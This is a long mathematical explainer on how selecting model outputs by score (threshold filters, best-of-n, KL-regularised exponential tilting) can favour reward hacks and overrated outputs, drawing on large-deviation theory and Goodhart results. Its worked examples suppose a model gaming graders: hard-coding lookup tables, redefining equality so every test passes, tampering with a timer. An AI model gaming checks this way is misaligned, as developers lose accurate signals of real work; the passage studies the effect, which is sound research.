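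The last assumption concerns the set of distributions that satisfy the condition. The simplest version requires this set to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The distributions with an average of at least 4.5 form a convex set. Cattiaux and Gozlan also give a version for sets that are not convex, provided that exactly one distribution in the set is closest to the original. A condition can also be too narrow. For example, an odd number of rolls can never average exactly 4.5. Cattiaux and Gozlan show that, for many conditions on averages, allowing a margin of error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n is enough.

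### When two routes are equally good, or nearly so

Suppose the filter keeps runs of die rolls that average either at least 4.5 or at most 2.5. By symmetry, the two outcomes have the same rate. However long the runs are, half of the kept ones look like rolls of a die tilted towards six and half like rolls of a die tilted towards one. Averaged over all the kept runs, a single roll has a mean of 3.5 and comes up one or six with probability 0.20 each, but almost no individual run looks like that average. The rolls within a kept run are also not independent, since a first roll of six raises the probability that the run is a high one from 50% to 86%.

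If the two rates differ even slightly, the runs with the lower rate come to dominate as the number of rolls grows. For example, if the low runs must average at most 2.4, their rate is about 0.218, against 0.178 for the high runs. The low runs then make up 39% of the kept runs at 10 rolls, about 2% at 100 and less than one in 10¹⁶ at 1,000. So even when the theorem applies, a system can be too small for the likelier route to dominate. The gap in rates, multiplied by the number of parts, has to be well above one.

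The theory discards factors outside the exponent, so they are easy to overlook. For 100 rolls averaging at least 4.5, exp(−n × rate) alone gives a probability of 1.8 in 100 million, about twelve times too high. Yu gives a sharper form of Cramér's theorem that includes the missing factor, which shrinks like 1/√n. Such factors determine how the probability is split between two routes with equal rates, but they stop mattering as n grows if the rates differ.

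One of these factors is the probability that the base model picks the route. Touchette discusses the sum of a random choice, +1 or −1, and the average of n noise terms. Each choice gives the sum its own rate, and the smaller of the two is the overall rate. The probability of each choice does not appear in that rate because it doesn't shrink as n grows.

The same structure can arise in a coding project. Suppose a model decides once, at the start of each project, whether to hack, and chooses to hack in only 0.1% of projects. Each project has n parts, each with its own test. An honest part passes with probability 80% and a hacked part with probability 90%, independently of the others. The developer keeps only projects in which every part passes.

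| Parts in the project | Hack share, approach chosen once | Share of parts hacked, approach chosen afresh for each part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.11% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.11% |

When the model chooses once for the whole project, the filter multiplies the odds of a hack by 90/80 for every part. Hacks overtake honest work at about 59 parts, even though the base model is honest in 99.9% of projects. When the model chooses afresh for each part, the filter multiplies the odds for each decision by 90/80 only once, so the changes don't accumulate.

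As before, premise three holds for the likeliest way of passing but not for the most common approach. Being more common initially makes no difference in the limit unless the rates are tied. The event must also be very rare before the limit is a good approximation. In the example, only about one project in 37 million passes at 100 parts.

### A program or proof graded once

A developer who filters programs usually draws one program, gives it one score and keeps or discards it. The theorems apply only if some quantity in this process corresponds to n.

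Tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates one after another, are an obvious candidate, since a long program contains thousands of them. The logarithm of a program's probability is a sum over its tokens, but its score generally isn't, because one wrong character can make every test fail, while most other characters could change without affecting any test. The tokens also depend heavily on one another, since the first few lines may commit the program to an approach.

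Tests are a more promising case because the score is often an average, the fraction of tests passed, but all the tests run on the same program. A correct program passes however many tests are run, so as tests are added, the probability of an honest pass levels off at the probability of writing a correct program. In the theory's terms, the rate of an honest pass is zero. A lookup table, by contrast, needs another correct entry for each added test.

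Suppose a base model writes a correct program in 4% of draws. In another 1%, it writes a program that redefines the equality operator so that every test passes. In another 10%, it writes a lookup table whose entries are each right with probability 99%, independently of the rest. All its other programs fail.

| Number of tests | Correct programs | Lookup tables | Redefined equality |
|---|---|---|---|
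| 10 | 28% | 64% | 7% |
| 100 | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 80% | under 0.01% | 20% |

Lookup tables make up most of the passing programs at 10 tests and almost none at 1,000. This exponential decline is a real large-deviation effect. The other two routes both have a decay rate of zero, so they keep their four-to-one ratio from the base model however many tests of this kind there are. Adding tests therefore eliminates hacks that need separate luck on each test, but not those that defeat the grader in one step.

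A proof has more of the right structure, because it consists of many steps and every step must be correct. If each step had an independent chance of failure, the probability of a correct proof would fall exponentially with its length. But real steps are not independent, because they share lemmas and definitions, and an early choice of strategy affects how hard later steps are. Exploiting the software that checks the proof would be a single choice, and its success rate need not depend on the proof's length.

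The Gibbs principle fits best when a developer filters whole batches. In the earlier pass/fail example, the base model produces 4% honest solutions, 1% hacks and 95% failures. Suppose the developer keeps only batches of 1,000 independent outputs in which at least half pass. Such batches would be astronomically rare. By the Gibbs principle, a typical one would contain about 40% honest solutions, 10% hacks and 50% failures. This mix is an exponential tilt of the base model, and it also keeps the ratio of honest solutions to hacks at four to one.

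The route-share identity is still the better tool for one output with one score, because it needs no assumption about the number of parts. However, it does not guarantee that a single route will dominate.

### A rising threshold is not a growing system

Cramér's theorem fixes the required average and lets the number of parts grow. A developer who raises the passing score from 90 to 95 moves the threshold instead, while the output remains a single draw. Both changes make the event rarer, but only the growing system has theorems showing that one route is favoured under broad conditions.

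As the threshold rises, the outcome depends on how quickly high scores become rarer in each route, as in the bell-curve example. If both routes' chances of reaching t fell in proportion to exp(−t), their shares would stay the same at every threshold. If the score has a maximum, such as all tests passed, the shares stop changing once the threshold reaches it.

The most common route can even keep alternating as the threshold rises, however high it goes. For example, if honest outputs can score only even numbers and hacks only odd ones, and each score is a hundred times rarer than the one below it, then about 99% of the kept outputs are honest at a threshold of 10. At 11, about 99% are hacks, and at 12, about 99% are honest again.

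Biret, Broniatowski and Cao (2016), in *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation*, study systems in which the required average rises as the number of parts, n, increases. They assume tails that fall faster than any simple exponential. If the required average rises slowly enough, each part still follows a tilted distribution, and any fixed number of parts still become independent in the limit. For tails like those of a bell curve, this means rising more slowly than √n. When the average rises in proportion to √n, the tilt needs a correction and the independence fails. They also cite a result for still more extreme conditions, under which every part ends up close to the required average. In the kept runs of die rolls, by contrast, about one roll in eighteen was still a one.

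## Three ways of selecting for reward: a threshold, the best of n, and exponential tilting

Under premise one, threshold filtering, best-of-n and exponential tilting are roughly the same operation. Tilting is especially important because it is the result that a common form of reinforcement learning would ideally reach. The three methods agree in some cases, but they can differ enormously in how likely they make a rare output with an unusually high score.

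### Tilting as the best trade between score and distance

If one output scores higher than all the others, a model trained only to maximise its average score does best by always producing that output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be a bad result even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, because the model would lose all its variety. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a new distribution q and a base model p, they maximise

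J(q) = (average score under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best q turns out to be an exponential tilt with λ = 1/β, so a weaker penalty means a stronger tilt.

Let s(y) be the score of output y, and let Z be the sum of p(y) exp(λs(y)) over all outputs. The tilted distribution is p_λ(y) = p(y) exp(λs(y)) / Z.

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives λs(y) = ln(p_λ(y)/p(y)) + ln Z.
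2. Averaging over outputs drawn from q turns the left side into λ times the average score.
3. Subtracting KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)), cancels the base model and leaves λJ(q) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ p_λ).
4. Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The tilted distribution is therefore the only maximum.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a proof along these lines for any score with an upper bound, which keeps Z finite. Yang and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence from the base model, and show that the distribution with the highest average score within that limit is again a tilt.

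Threshold filtering also stays as close to the base model as its condition allows, but the condition is stricter. *Every* output must score at least t, whereas a tilt only requires the *average* score to reach a given level, as with the tilted die.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, exp(λ × score) is the evidence for each output, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Threshold filtering fits the same scheme, with evidence of 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for those that fail. Both methods therefore update the base model by Bayes' rule, and in this broad sense premise one is right.

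However, thresholding and tilting condition on different events. A developer could produce tilted outputs by drawing from the base model and keeping each output with probability exp(λ × (score − highest possible score)). If scores run from 0 to 3 and λ is 5, the developer keeps every output that scores 3, about one in 22,000 of those that score 1, and about one in 3.3 million of those that score 0. Tilting is equivalent to conditioning on an output being kept under this rule, which is very different from conditioning on a score of at least 1.

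The developer also chooses how strong the evidence is. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines that strength, so an unreliable witness counts for less. Here λ need not reflect how reliable the grader is, and doubling it has the same effect as counting the same score twice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such choices, but they argue that it distinguishes a bad target distribution from a failure of training to reach the target.

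### Best-of-n as a threshold set by rivals

An output wins a best-of-n contest if it beats the other n − 1 draws. Best-of-n therefore acts like a filter with a random threshold, the highest score among the rivals. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when no two outputs have the same score. The probability of returning output y is

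F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the chance that a base draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the probability that none of the n draws beats y. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which all of them fall short of y.

With a pass/fail grader, best-of-n returns a failure only if every draw fails. In the earlier pass/fail example, where 95% of draws fail, the chance of this is 0.95ⁿ, or 0.6% for n = 100. If the developer breaks ties at random, the ratio among passing outputs stays at four honest solutions to one hack, whatever the value of n.

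Best-of-n moves the model a surprisingly short distance. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the base model is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. To derive it, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of base draws that score lower. If every single output is very improbable, the ranks of base draws are spread evenly. The winner's rank then has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u), and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n.

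Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same output twice.

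Ties between scores have a similar effect to repeated outputs. In the pass/fail example, best-of-100 moves the model 2.94 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. However large n is, the model can't move more than ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which is how far a filter that keeps every pass would move it. A developer who used the formula to measure selection with a pass/fail grader could greatly overstate how far the model had moved.

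### When best-of-n and tilting agree

Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n approaches tilting in a simplified setting. Each output is a sequence of m tokens drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and its score is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Best-of-n samples n = exp(mδ) outputs, where δ is the KL budget per token. As m grows, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the tilted one, divided by m, approaches zero.

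Die rolls illustrate why n has to grow so quickly. The tilted die with an average of 4.5 is 0.178 nats from a fair one, so matching it over 100 rolls takes exp(17.8), or about 54 million, runs. The best of that many runs typically averages a little over 4.4, and this average approaches 4.5 as the runs get longer and n grows to match. The best run's mix of faces also approaches that of the tilted die, for the same reason as in the Gibbs conditioning principle.

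The proof compares the two methods by their scores. Best-of-n stays within the budget, because its KL divergence from the base model is at most ln n = mδ. Its average score per token approaches that of the tilt, which is the best possible within the budget. Yang and colleagues also show that any distribution within the budget that nearly matches the best score must be close to the tilt. Its divergence from the tilt is at most λ times its shortfall in score.

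Best-of-n and exponential tilting can differ noticeably for short outputs, because tilting keeps independent tokens independent and best-of-n doesn't. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, each output has two tokens and the developer picks the better of two outputs. The highest-scoring token appears in each position 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both 11.2% of the time, but it does so only 7.8% of the time, since one high-scoring token is often enough for an output to be picked.

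Tokens in real text are not independent, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to Markov sequences, in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones. The score must be a sum of local rewards, each depending on adjacent steps. The divergence per token again vanishes when n = exp(mδ). Under the tilt, the probability of each step depends on that step's reward and on the later rewards it makes available.

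Local rewards can penalize repetition, but they can't capture whether a whole program passes its tests. The sequence must also be able to get from any state to any other, so its beginning eventually stops affecting what follows. This excludes a model whose first few lines commit the rest of the program to special-casing the tests.

Both results are also about KL divergence *per token*, and the total divergence may keep growing. Even if the total stays fixed, the route can change almost completely. Suppose two models write identically once they have chosen an approach, but one chooses to hack in 1% of outputs and the other in 99%. The divergence between them is about 4.5 nats, however long the outputs are. For programs of 1,000 tokens that is 0.0045 nats per token, and it approaches zero as programs get longer. Two methods could therefore pass this test of closeness while almost always taking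 different routes.

For a single draw, Balasundaram and Rameshwar found exactly when the methods coincide. Best-of-n multiplies the base probability density at each score by a multiple of Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the chance that a base draw scores lower. Tilting multiplies it by a multiple of exp(λ × score). The two can match at every score only if F itself rises exponentially up to some maximum:

F = exp(λ × (score − maximum) / (n − 1)).

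In other words, outputs must cluster near the top of the scale, with larger shortfalls exponentially rarer. This condition requires a continuous range of scores, but a large finite vocabulary comes close to meeting it. For a version with d equally likely words, the paper shows that the divergence is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for best-of-10 with 100 words. A grader that gives most outputs low scores and a few very high ones produces nearly the opposite distribution.

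### A rare exploit with a very high score

Adding one more route to the pass/fail example shows how far the methods can differ. Failures score 0, and honest solutions and ordinary hacks score 1. A new exploit has a base probability of one in a million but scores 3. It could score that high if the grader gives extra credit for speed and the exploit tampers with the timer.

| Method | Failures | Honest solutions | Ordinary hacks | Rare exploit | KL from base model (nats) |
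|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Threshold of 1 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.002% | 3.0 |
| Best of 100 | 0.6% | 79.5% | 19.9% | 0.01% | 2.9 |
| Tilt, λ = 4 | 25% | 57% | 14% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Tilt, λ = 5 | 8% | 51% | 13% | 28% | 4.9 |
| Tilt, λ = 6 | 1% | 19% | 5% | 76% | 10.6 |

The threshold of 1 gives the exploit's score of 3 no more weight than any other passing score, so the exploit remains a negligible fraction of the samples kept. Best-of-100 returns the exploit whenever it appears among the 100 draws, which happens in about one of every 10,000 runs. Exponential tilting can make the exploit the most likely route, even though the base model is 50,000 times as likely to pass by one of the other two routes.

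Tilting multiplies an output's relative probability by a fixed factor, e^λ, for each extra point of score. At λ = 5 that factor is about 148, so the exploit's two-point lead over an honest solution multiplies its relative probability by about 22,000. That doesn't quite make up for the exploit being 40,000 times rarer under the base model. At λ = 6 the lead multiplies it by about 163,000, which makes the exploit about four times as likely as an honest solution.

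GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a general formula for the crossover. Two outputs are equally likely under the tilt when

β = (difference in score) / (difference in log base probability).

For the exploit and the honest route, this gives β = 0.19, or λ = 5.3. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two high-scoring regions, one that scored 0.75 and another that scored 1 but was about seven times rarer in the base model. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the preferred region switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

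Tilting harder explains only part of the contrast in the table. At λ = 4.46 the tilt moves the model 2.94 nats, the same distance as best-of-100, but the exploit makes up 11% of the tilt's outputs and only 0.01% of best-of-100's. The tilt also leaves 16% failures, compared with 0.6%, yet its average score is higher, 1.06 against 0.99, because the exploit's extra points more than offset the additional failures. A developer who looks only at the average score would therefore prefer the tilt, even though best-of-100 is the better choice for getting outputs that pass.

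This difference is easy to miss in a KL comparison. Yang and colleagues generated base models and scores at random and compared the two methods at matched budgets. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt was always below 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000, and with fewer than ten it was below 0.5. In the example here, the divergence is 0.29 nats, even though the exploit's share differs by a factor of about 1,000. The divergence is small because it is an average over outputs from best-of-n, which hardly ever include the exploit. Randomly generated scores may also seldom contain an outlier like the exploit's.

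Best-of-n and threshold filters depend only on which outputs score higher, while tilting also depends on how much higher. If the exploit scored 2 instead of 3, its share at λ = 6 would fall from 76% to under 1%. If it scored 4, its share would be 99.9%. Under best-of-100, its share would stay at 0.01% in both cases. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't affect best-of-n, but it multiplies the effective λ by ten.

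Premise three therefore needs a different formula for tilting. The share of a route R is

P(R) × (average of exp(λ × score) within R) / Z.

The average of the exponentials replaces the pass chance in the route-share identity. Because exponentials grow quickly, a few very high scores can dominate this average. The route with the largest share after tilting therefore need not be the one most likely to pass, or even the one most likely to reach any threshold below the exploit's score.

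Tilting also produces more hacks than best-of-n in the earlier bell-curve example, where 99% of outputs were honest attempts and the hacks' scores were twice as spread out as the honest ones. Best-of-500 moves that model 5.2 nats and returns hacks 28% of the time, while a tilt of the same distance returns them about 48% of the time. The gap is much smaller than with the rare exploit because the hacks' high scores tail off gradually, whereas the exploit scored far above everything else.

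Filtering can also favour the exploit, but only if the developer sets a high threshold or draws very many outputs. A threshold of 3 keeps only the exploit and needs about a million draws per kept output. Best-of-n returns the exploit half the time once n reaches about 693,000. Producing the λ = 5 tilt by randomly keeping or discarding outputs would take about 281,000 draws per kept output. Reinforcement learning targets the tilt without directly requiring that many draws per output, but it may never encounter a one-in-a-million exploit.

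Tilting cannot select a route whose base probability is exactly zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make this point in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* about a training method whose target is a tilted version of a frozen model. Such a target can only reweight behaviour the frozen model already has. Standard language models give every sequence some positive probability, so this rules out very little in principle.

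### When routes tie for the highest score

Tilting multiplies the probabilities of outputs with the same score by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same for every λ. As λ grows, lower-scoring outputs become negligible, and the tilted distribution approaches the base model conditioned on the highest possible score. Best-of-n has the same limit as n grows. In the rare-exploit example, both methods produce only the exploit in the limit. If the grader capped every score at 1, both would instead produce honest solutions and hacks in their base proportions.

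Dymetman works out the pass/fail case in detail. If the base model passes with probability a, reaching a pass rate of μ requires

λ = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − a)/a).

For a 90% pass rate, λ is 4.4 if the base model passes 10% of the time, 2.2 if it passes half the time and 0 if it already passes 90% of the time. You therefore can't tell from λ alone how hard the developer is selecting. In the original example, where the base pass rate is 5%, reaching 90% takes λ = 5.1 and reaching 99% takes λ = 7.5. As λ increases, the KL divergence from the base model rises towards 3.0 nats, its value for a filter that keeps every pass and discards every failure. The ratio of honest solutions to hacks is four to one at every λ.

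Without a penalty, a model that always writes the same passing program scores as well as one that writes every passing program the base model can. Any positive penalty, however weak, breaks the tie in favour of writing passing programs in the same proportions as the base model. Dymetman's result describes the ideal optimum, but he argues that real models trained with a very weak penalty may collapse onto a few passing outputs instead.

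The mathematics in GX-Chen and colleagues' paper agrees with this result, although the title seems to contradict it. They use "mode collapse" for two different properties of the optimum. When scores differ and the penalty is weak, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring outputs. When scores tie, the optimum keeps the base model's ratios, so an output that was rarer than others with the same score stays rarer by the same factor.

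In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. The optimum would be this one-sided only if the base model almost never answered 2. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, attribute such narrowing under reinforcement learning to the optimisation process, because the ideal solution preserves the ratios between equally correct outputs.

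They contrast this with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The ideal solution is also a tilt of the base model, but the exponent measures how much the sample answers raise the copy's probability of each output. Common solutions are more likely to resemble the samples, so the optimum itself can widen the gap in probability between two equally correct routes. A pass/fail score therefore doesn't guarantee that correct routes keep their base proportions if the training method also favors some of them over others.

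With a graded score, the tilt roughly preserves the base proportions of two outputs only if their scores are very close. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used setting, which corresponds to λ = 1,000. At that strength, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies an output's relative probability by more than 10⁴³. Under the ideal tilt, a score of 1.011, rather than 3, would be enough for the one-in-a-million exploit to overtake the honest route.

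## High scores that come from grading error or luck

In the rare-exploit example, a lead of 0.011 points was enough for the exploit to win under a strong tilt. Many graders make larger errors on ordinary outputs. Selecting for high scores favours outputs the grader has overrated, so a filter can keep a lot of poor work even if none of it contains an exploit.

### True quality plus error

Write the score S of an output as

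S = V + X,

where V is its true quality and X is the grader's error, both measured in points. This is always possible, because X is simply the difference between the score and the truth. The results depend on what else we assume about X.

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We can then find, in four steps, the average quality of outputs that score exactly t.

1. For any fixed number k, the covariance of V − kS with S is var(V) − k × (var(V) + var(X)).
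2. Choosing k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)) makes that covariance zero.
3. For bell curves, zero covariance means independence. Knowing that S = t therefore tells us nothing about V − kS, which still averages zero.
4. The average of V must then be kt:

E[V | S = t] = t × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If quality and error are equally spread out, k is one half. Outputs that score 4 then have an average quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. If the standard deviation of the error is twice that of quality, its variance is four times as large and k is one fifth. A score of 4 is then, on average, 0.8 points of quality and 3.2 of error.

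Selection still works in both cases because twice the score means twice the quality on average. The grader's errors only make selection less efficient. The light-tailed large-deviation examples behave the same way, with many moderate contributions making up a rare total.

### The single big jump

In *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, Lehtomaa (2015) works out how two independent, non-negative quantities with the same distribution share a known total as it grows. If their density falls like exp(−xᵃ), the two contribute equally when a is above 1, every split is equally likely when a = 1, and one quantity supplies nearly all of the total when a is below 1, which makes the tail heavy.

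For example, suppose two values add up to 10. If the density of each falls like a standard bell curve, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. If it falls like 1/(1 + x)⁴, 10 and 0 is about 115 times as likely as 5 and 5, so one extreme value and one ordinary one are more likely than two moderately unusual ones.

Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. *The principle of a single big jump* describes as folklore the fact that random walks with heavy-tailed steps reach great heights essentially through one very large step. One term can also dominate in some light-tailed cases, such as Lehtomaa's example of a density proportional to exp(−x − √x). Strong dependence between terms can break the principle, a problem that *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines. For instance, if two terms are always equal,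 neither can dominate.

The two terms in the sum V + X usually have different distributions. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, a very high sum almost always comes from a large error.

### What happens to quality as the threshold rises

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Theorem 5) that, under certain conditions, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold t rises. The theorem assumes that quality V and grading error X are independent and that V has a finite average. X must also be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. It means that, as x grows, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x approaches twice the chance that a single error exceeds x. The tail of V must be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t.

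The proof divides the outputs that reach t by their quality, using a margin h that grows much more slowly than t.

1. Outputs with quality below −h are rare to begin with, and they need an error above t + h.
2. Outputs with quality between −h and h need an error close to t. A heavy tail is so flat there that all of them have nearly the same chance of passing, so the filter hardly changes their mix.
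3. Outputs with quality between h and t − h need quality and error to be large together, which the single-big-jump principle makes unlikely.
4. Outputs with quality above t − h barely need any error, but they are much rarer than errors of that size.

Nearly all the kept outputs are therefore in the second group, and their quality is distributed as it was before filtering.

Theorem 6 gives the opposite result when the error has a very light tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, approaches zero as t rises. Bell curves satisfy this condition. If V is also independent of the error, has a finite average and has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept outputs grows without limit.

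A short formula shows why the tail matters so much. Suppose V follows a standard bell curve and X is any independent error with a smooth density. Integration by parts gives

E[V | S ≥ t] = f(t) / P(S ≥ t),

where f is the probability density of the score. The right-hand side is the rate at which a rising threshold discards the remaining outputs. If it is 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.01 discards about 0.5% of them. With bell-curve errors this rate keeps growing. With heavy-tailed errors it falls towards zero, because an output that clears a high threshold probably clears it by a wide margin.

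The table compares two graders whose errors both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One grader's errors are normally distributed, and the other's have density (2/π)/(1 + x²)².

| Threshold | Average quality, bell-curve error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error | Draws per kept output, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 | 200 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 | 880 |
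| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 | 4,500 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.15 | 37,000 |

At a threshold of 2, the heavy-tailed grader does slightly better than the bell-curve grader, because most of its errors are smaller. With the heavy-tailed grader, average quality peaks at about 1.4, near a threshold of 2.4, and then falls as the developer raises the threshold further, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. A developer who knew only the typical size of the errors couldn't tell the two graders apart. The bell-curve grader also has a practical limit, because a threshold of 10 would take more than a trillion draws per kept output.

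Some error distributions meet neither theorem's conditions. If the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to exp(−x), the ratio in Theorem 6 never drops below 37%, and the tail is too light for Theorem 5. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, the formula shows that average quality levels off at 1.

Premise three still holds, because the filter selects the most likely way of reaching the score. When grading errors are heavy-tailed, that way is an ordinary output that the grader has greatly overrated.

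### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Exponential tilting handles independent errors well when their tails are light enough. Since exp(λ(V + X)) equals exp(λV) × exp(λX), the tilt acts separately on quality V and error X. For a given λ, average quality rises exactly as much as it would with a perfect grader, and the error only uses up part of the KL budget.

With a heavy-tailed score, however, the average of exp(λS) is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and the objective it was supposed to maximise has no upper limit. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like.

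The construction raises the probability of scoring above some very high level t to c/t, which adds about c points or more to the average score. For example, if the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³ and the trained model should average at least 10 points more, the construction raises that probability to about 10/t.

- With t = 1,000, the trained model must exceed t in 1% of outputs, compared with one in a billion for the base model. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats.
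- With t = 100,000, it must exceed t in 0.01% of outputs. The base probability is now one in 10¹⁵, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats.

The jump in score grows faster than the logarithm of its rarity. If the base probability were exp(−t), the same gain would require about 10 nats at either level.

In the second case, the trained model behaves like the base model in 99.99% of outputs, so if quality is light-tailed, its true quality can hardly have improved. Kwa and colleagues call very high reward with no gain in quality *catastrophic Goodhart*. Their Theorem 3 extends the construction to models that write one token at a time.

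These theorems show that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that many other models also achieve very high reward. Like the one-in-a-million exploit, an output this rare may never come up in training.

Penalizing *Rényi divergence* instead of KL divergence can close the gap. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average factor by which the new model has raised its outputs' probabilities, whereas KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of those factors. In the example above, the Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 16.1 nats as the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0024. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 limits the gain in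 average reward. They assume that the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which excludes power laws.

They also show that the reward gain from best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). This limit doesn't guarantee quality, because when n is large, most of the top sample's score can still come from grading error.

### Errors that depend on the output

Theorems 5 and 6 both assume that the error is independent of quality, but Kwa and colleagues think real graders probably violate this assumption. Theorem 1 does not need it. Without independence, light tails no longer guarantee good results, even if the grader is right on average at every level of quality.

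In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, quality follows a standard bell curve. The grader makes no errors on outputs with quality below −1 or above 1. Its errors on the middling outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. At a threshold of 5, about 0.54% of draws are middling outputs with errors large enough to pass, and only 0.00003% have a quality of 5 or more. Middling outputs therefore make up more than 99.99% of those kept. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of the kept outputs approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the best middling outputs need the least error to pass, but quality stops improving in either case.

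A learned grader could easily have errors of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers fit a reward model to one distribution of replies and then use it to produce another, so accuracy on the first is weak evidence of accuracy on the second. The replies a reward model overrates tend to be repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated. These are lasting features of the text, and many also make a reply worse.

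*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Scores correlate positively with quality under the base model, so the grader looks useful. A threshold of 0.6 removes B and raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.88, but a threshold of 0.63 leaves only C, the worst of the three. Best-of-n also returns C more than half the time once n reaches 35. Heavy tails don't cause this, since every score lies between 0 and 1.

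### Scores with an upper limit

A score with a maximum can't strictly have a heavy tail. Neither can any score for a model that writes texts of limited length, because the model has finitely many possible outputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a score as heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to large enough values. The limits in the theorems then indicate a trend up to the highest available score.

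Clipping the scores at some maximum rules out the infinite rewards of Theorem 1, but it can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if the developer clipped its profits.

A threshold filter depends only on the order of the scores, so clipping them helps the developer only if the cap prevents a stricter threshold. In the three-output example, capping scores at 0.62 would make A and C tie, and A would supply 96% of the outputs at the top score.

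Work on bounded scores sometimes uses "heavy tail" in another sense. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use it to mean that many outputs score close to the maximum of 1. In their model, the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). About 32% of outputs score above 0.99 when κ = 4, which they call a heavy tail, and one in 100 million do when κ = 1/4, which they call a light tail. They recommend more cautious selection when the tail is heavy. A grader would not count as heavy-tailed in this sense if it gave one output in a million an absurdly high score, which is the main danger in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues.

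### What reward models' scores look like

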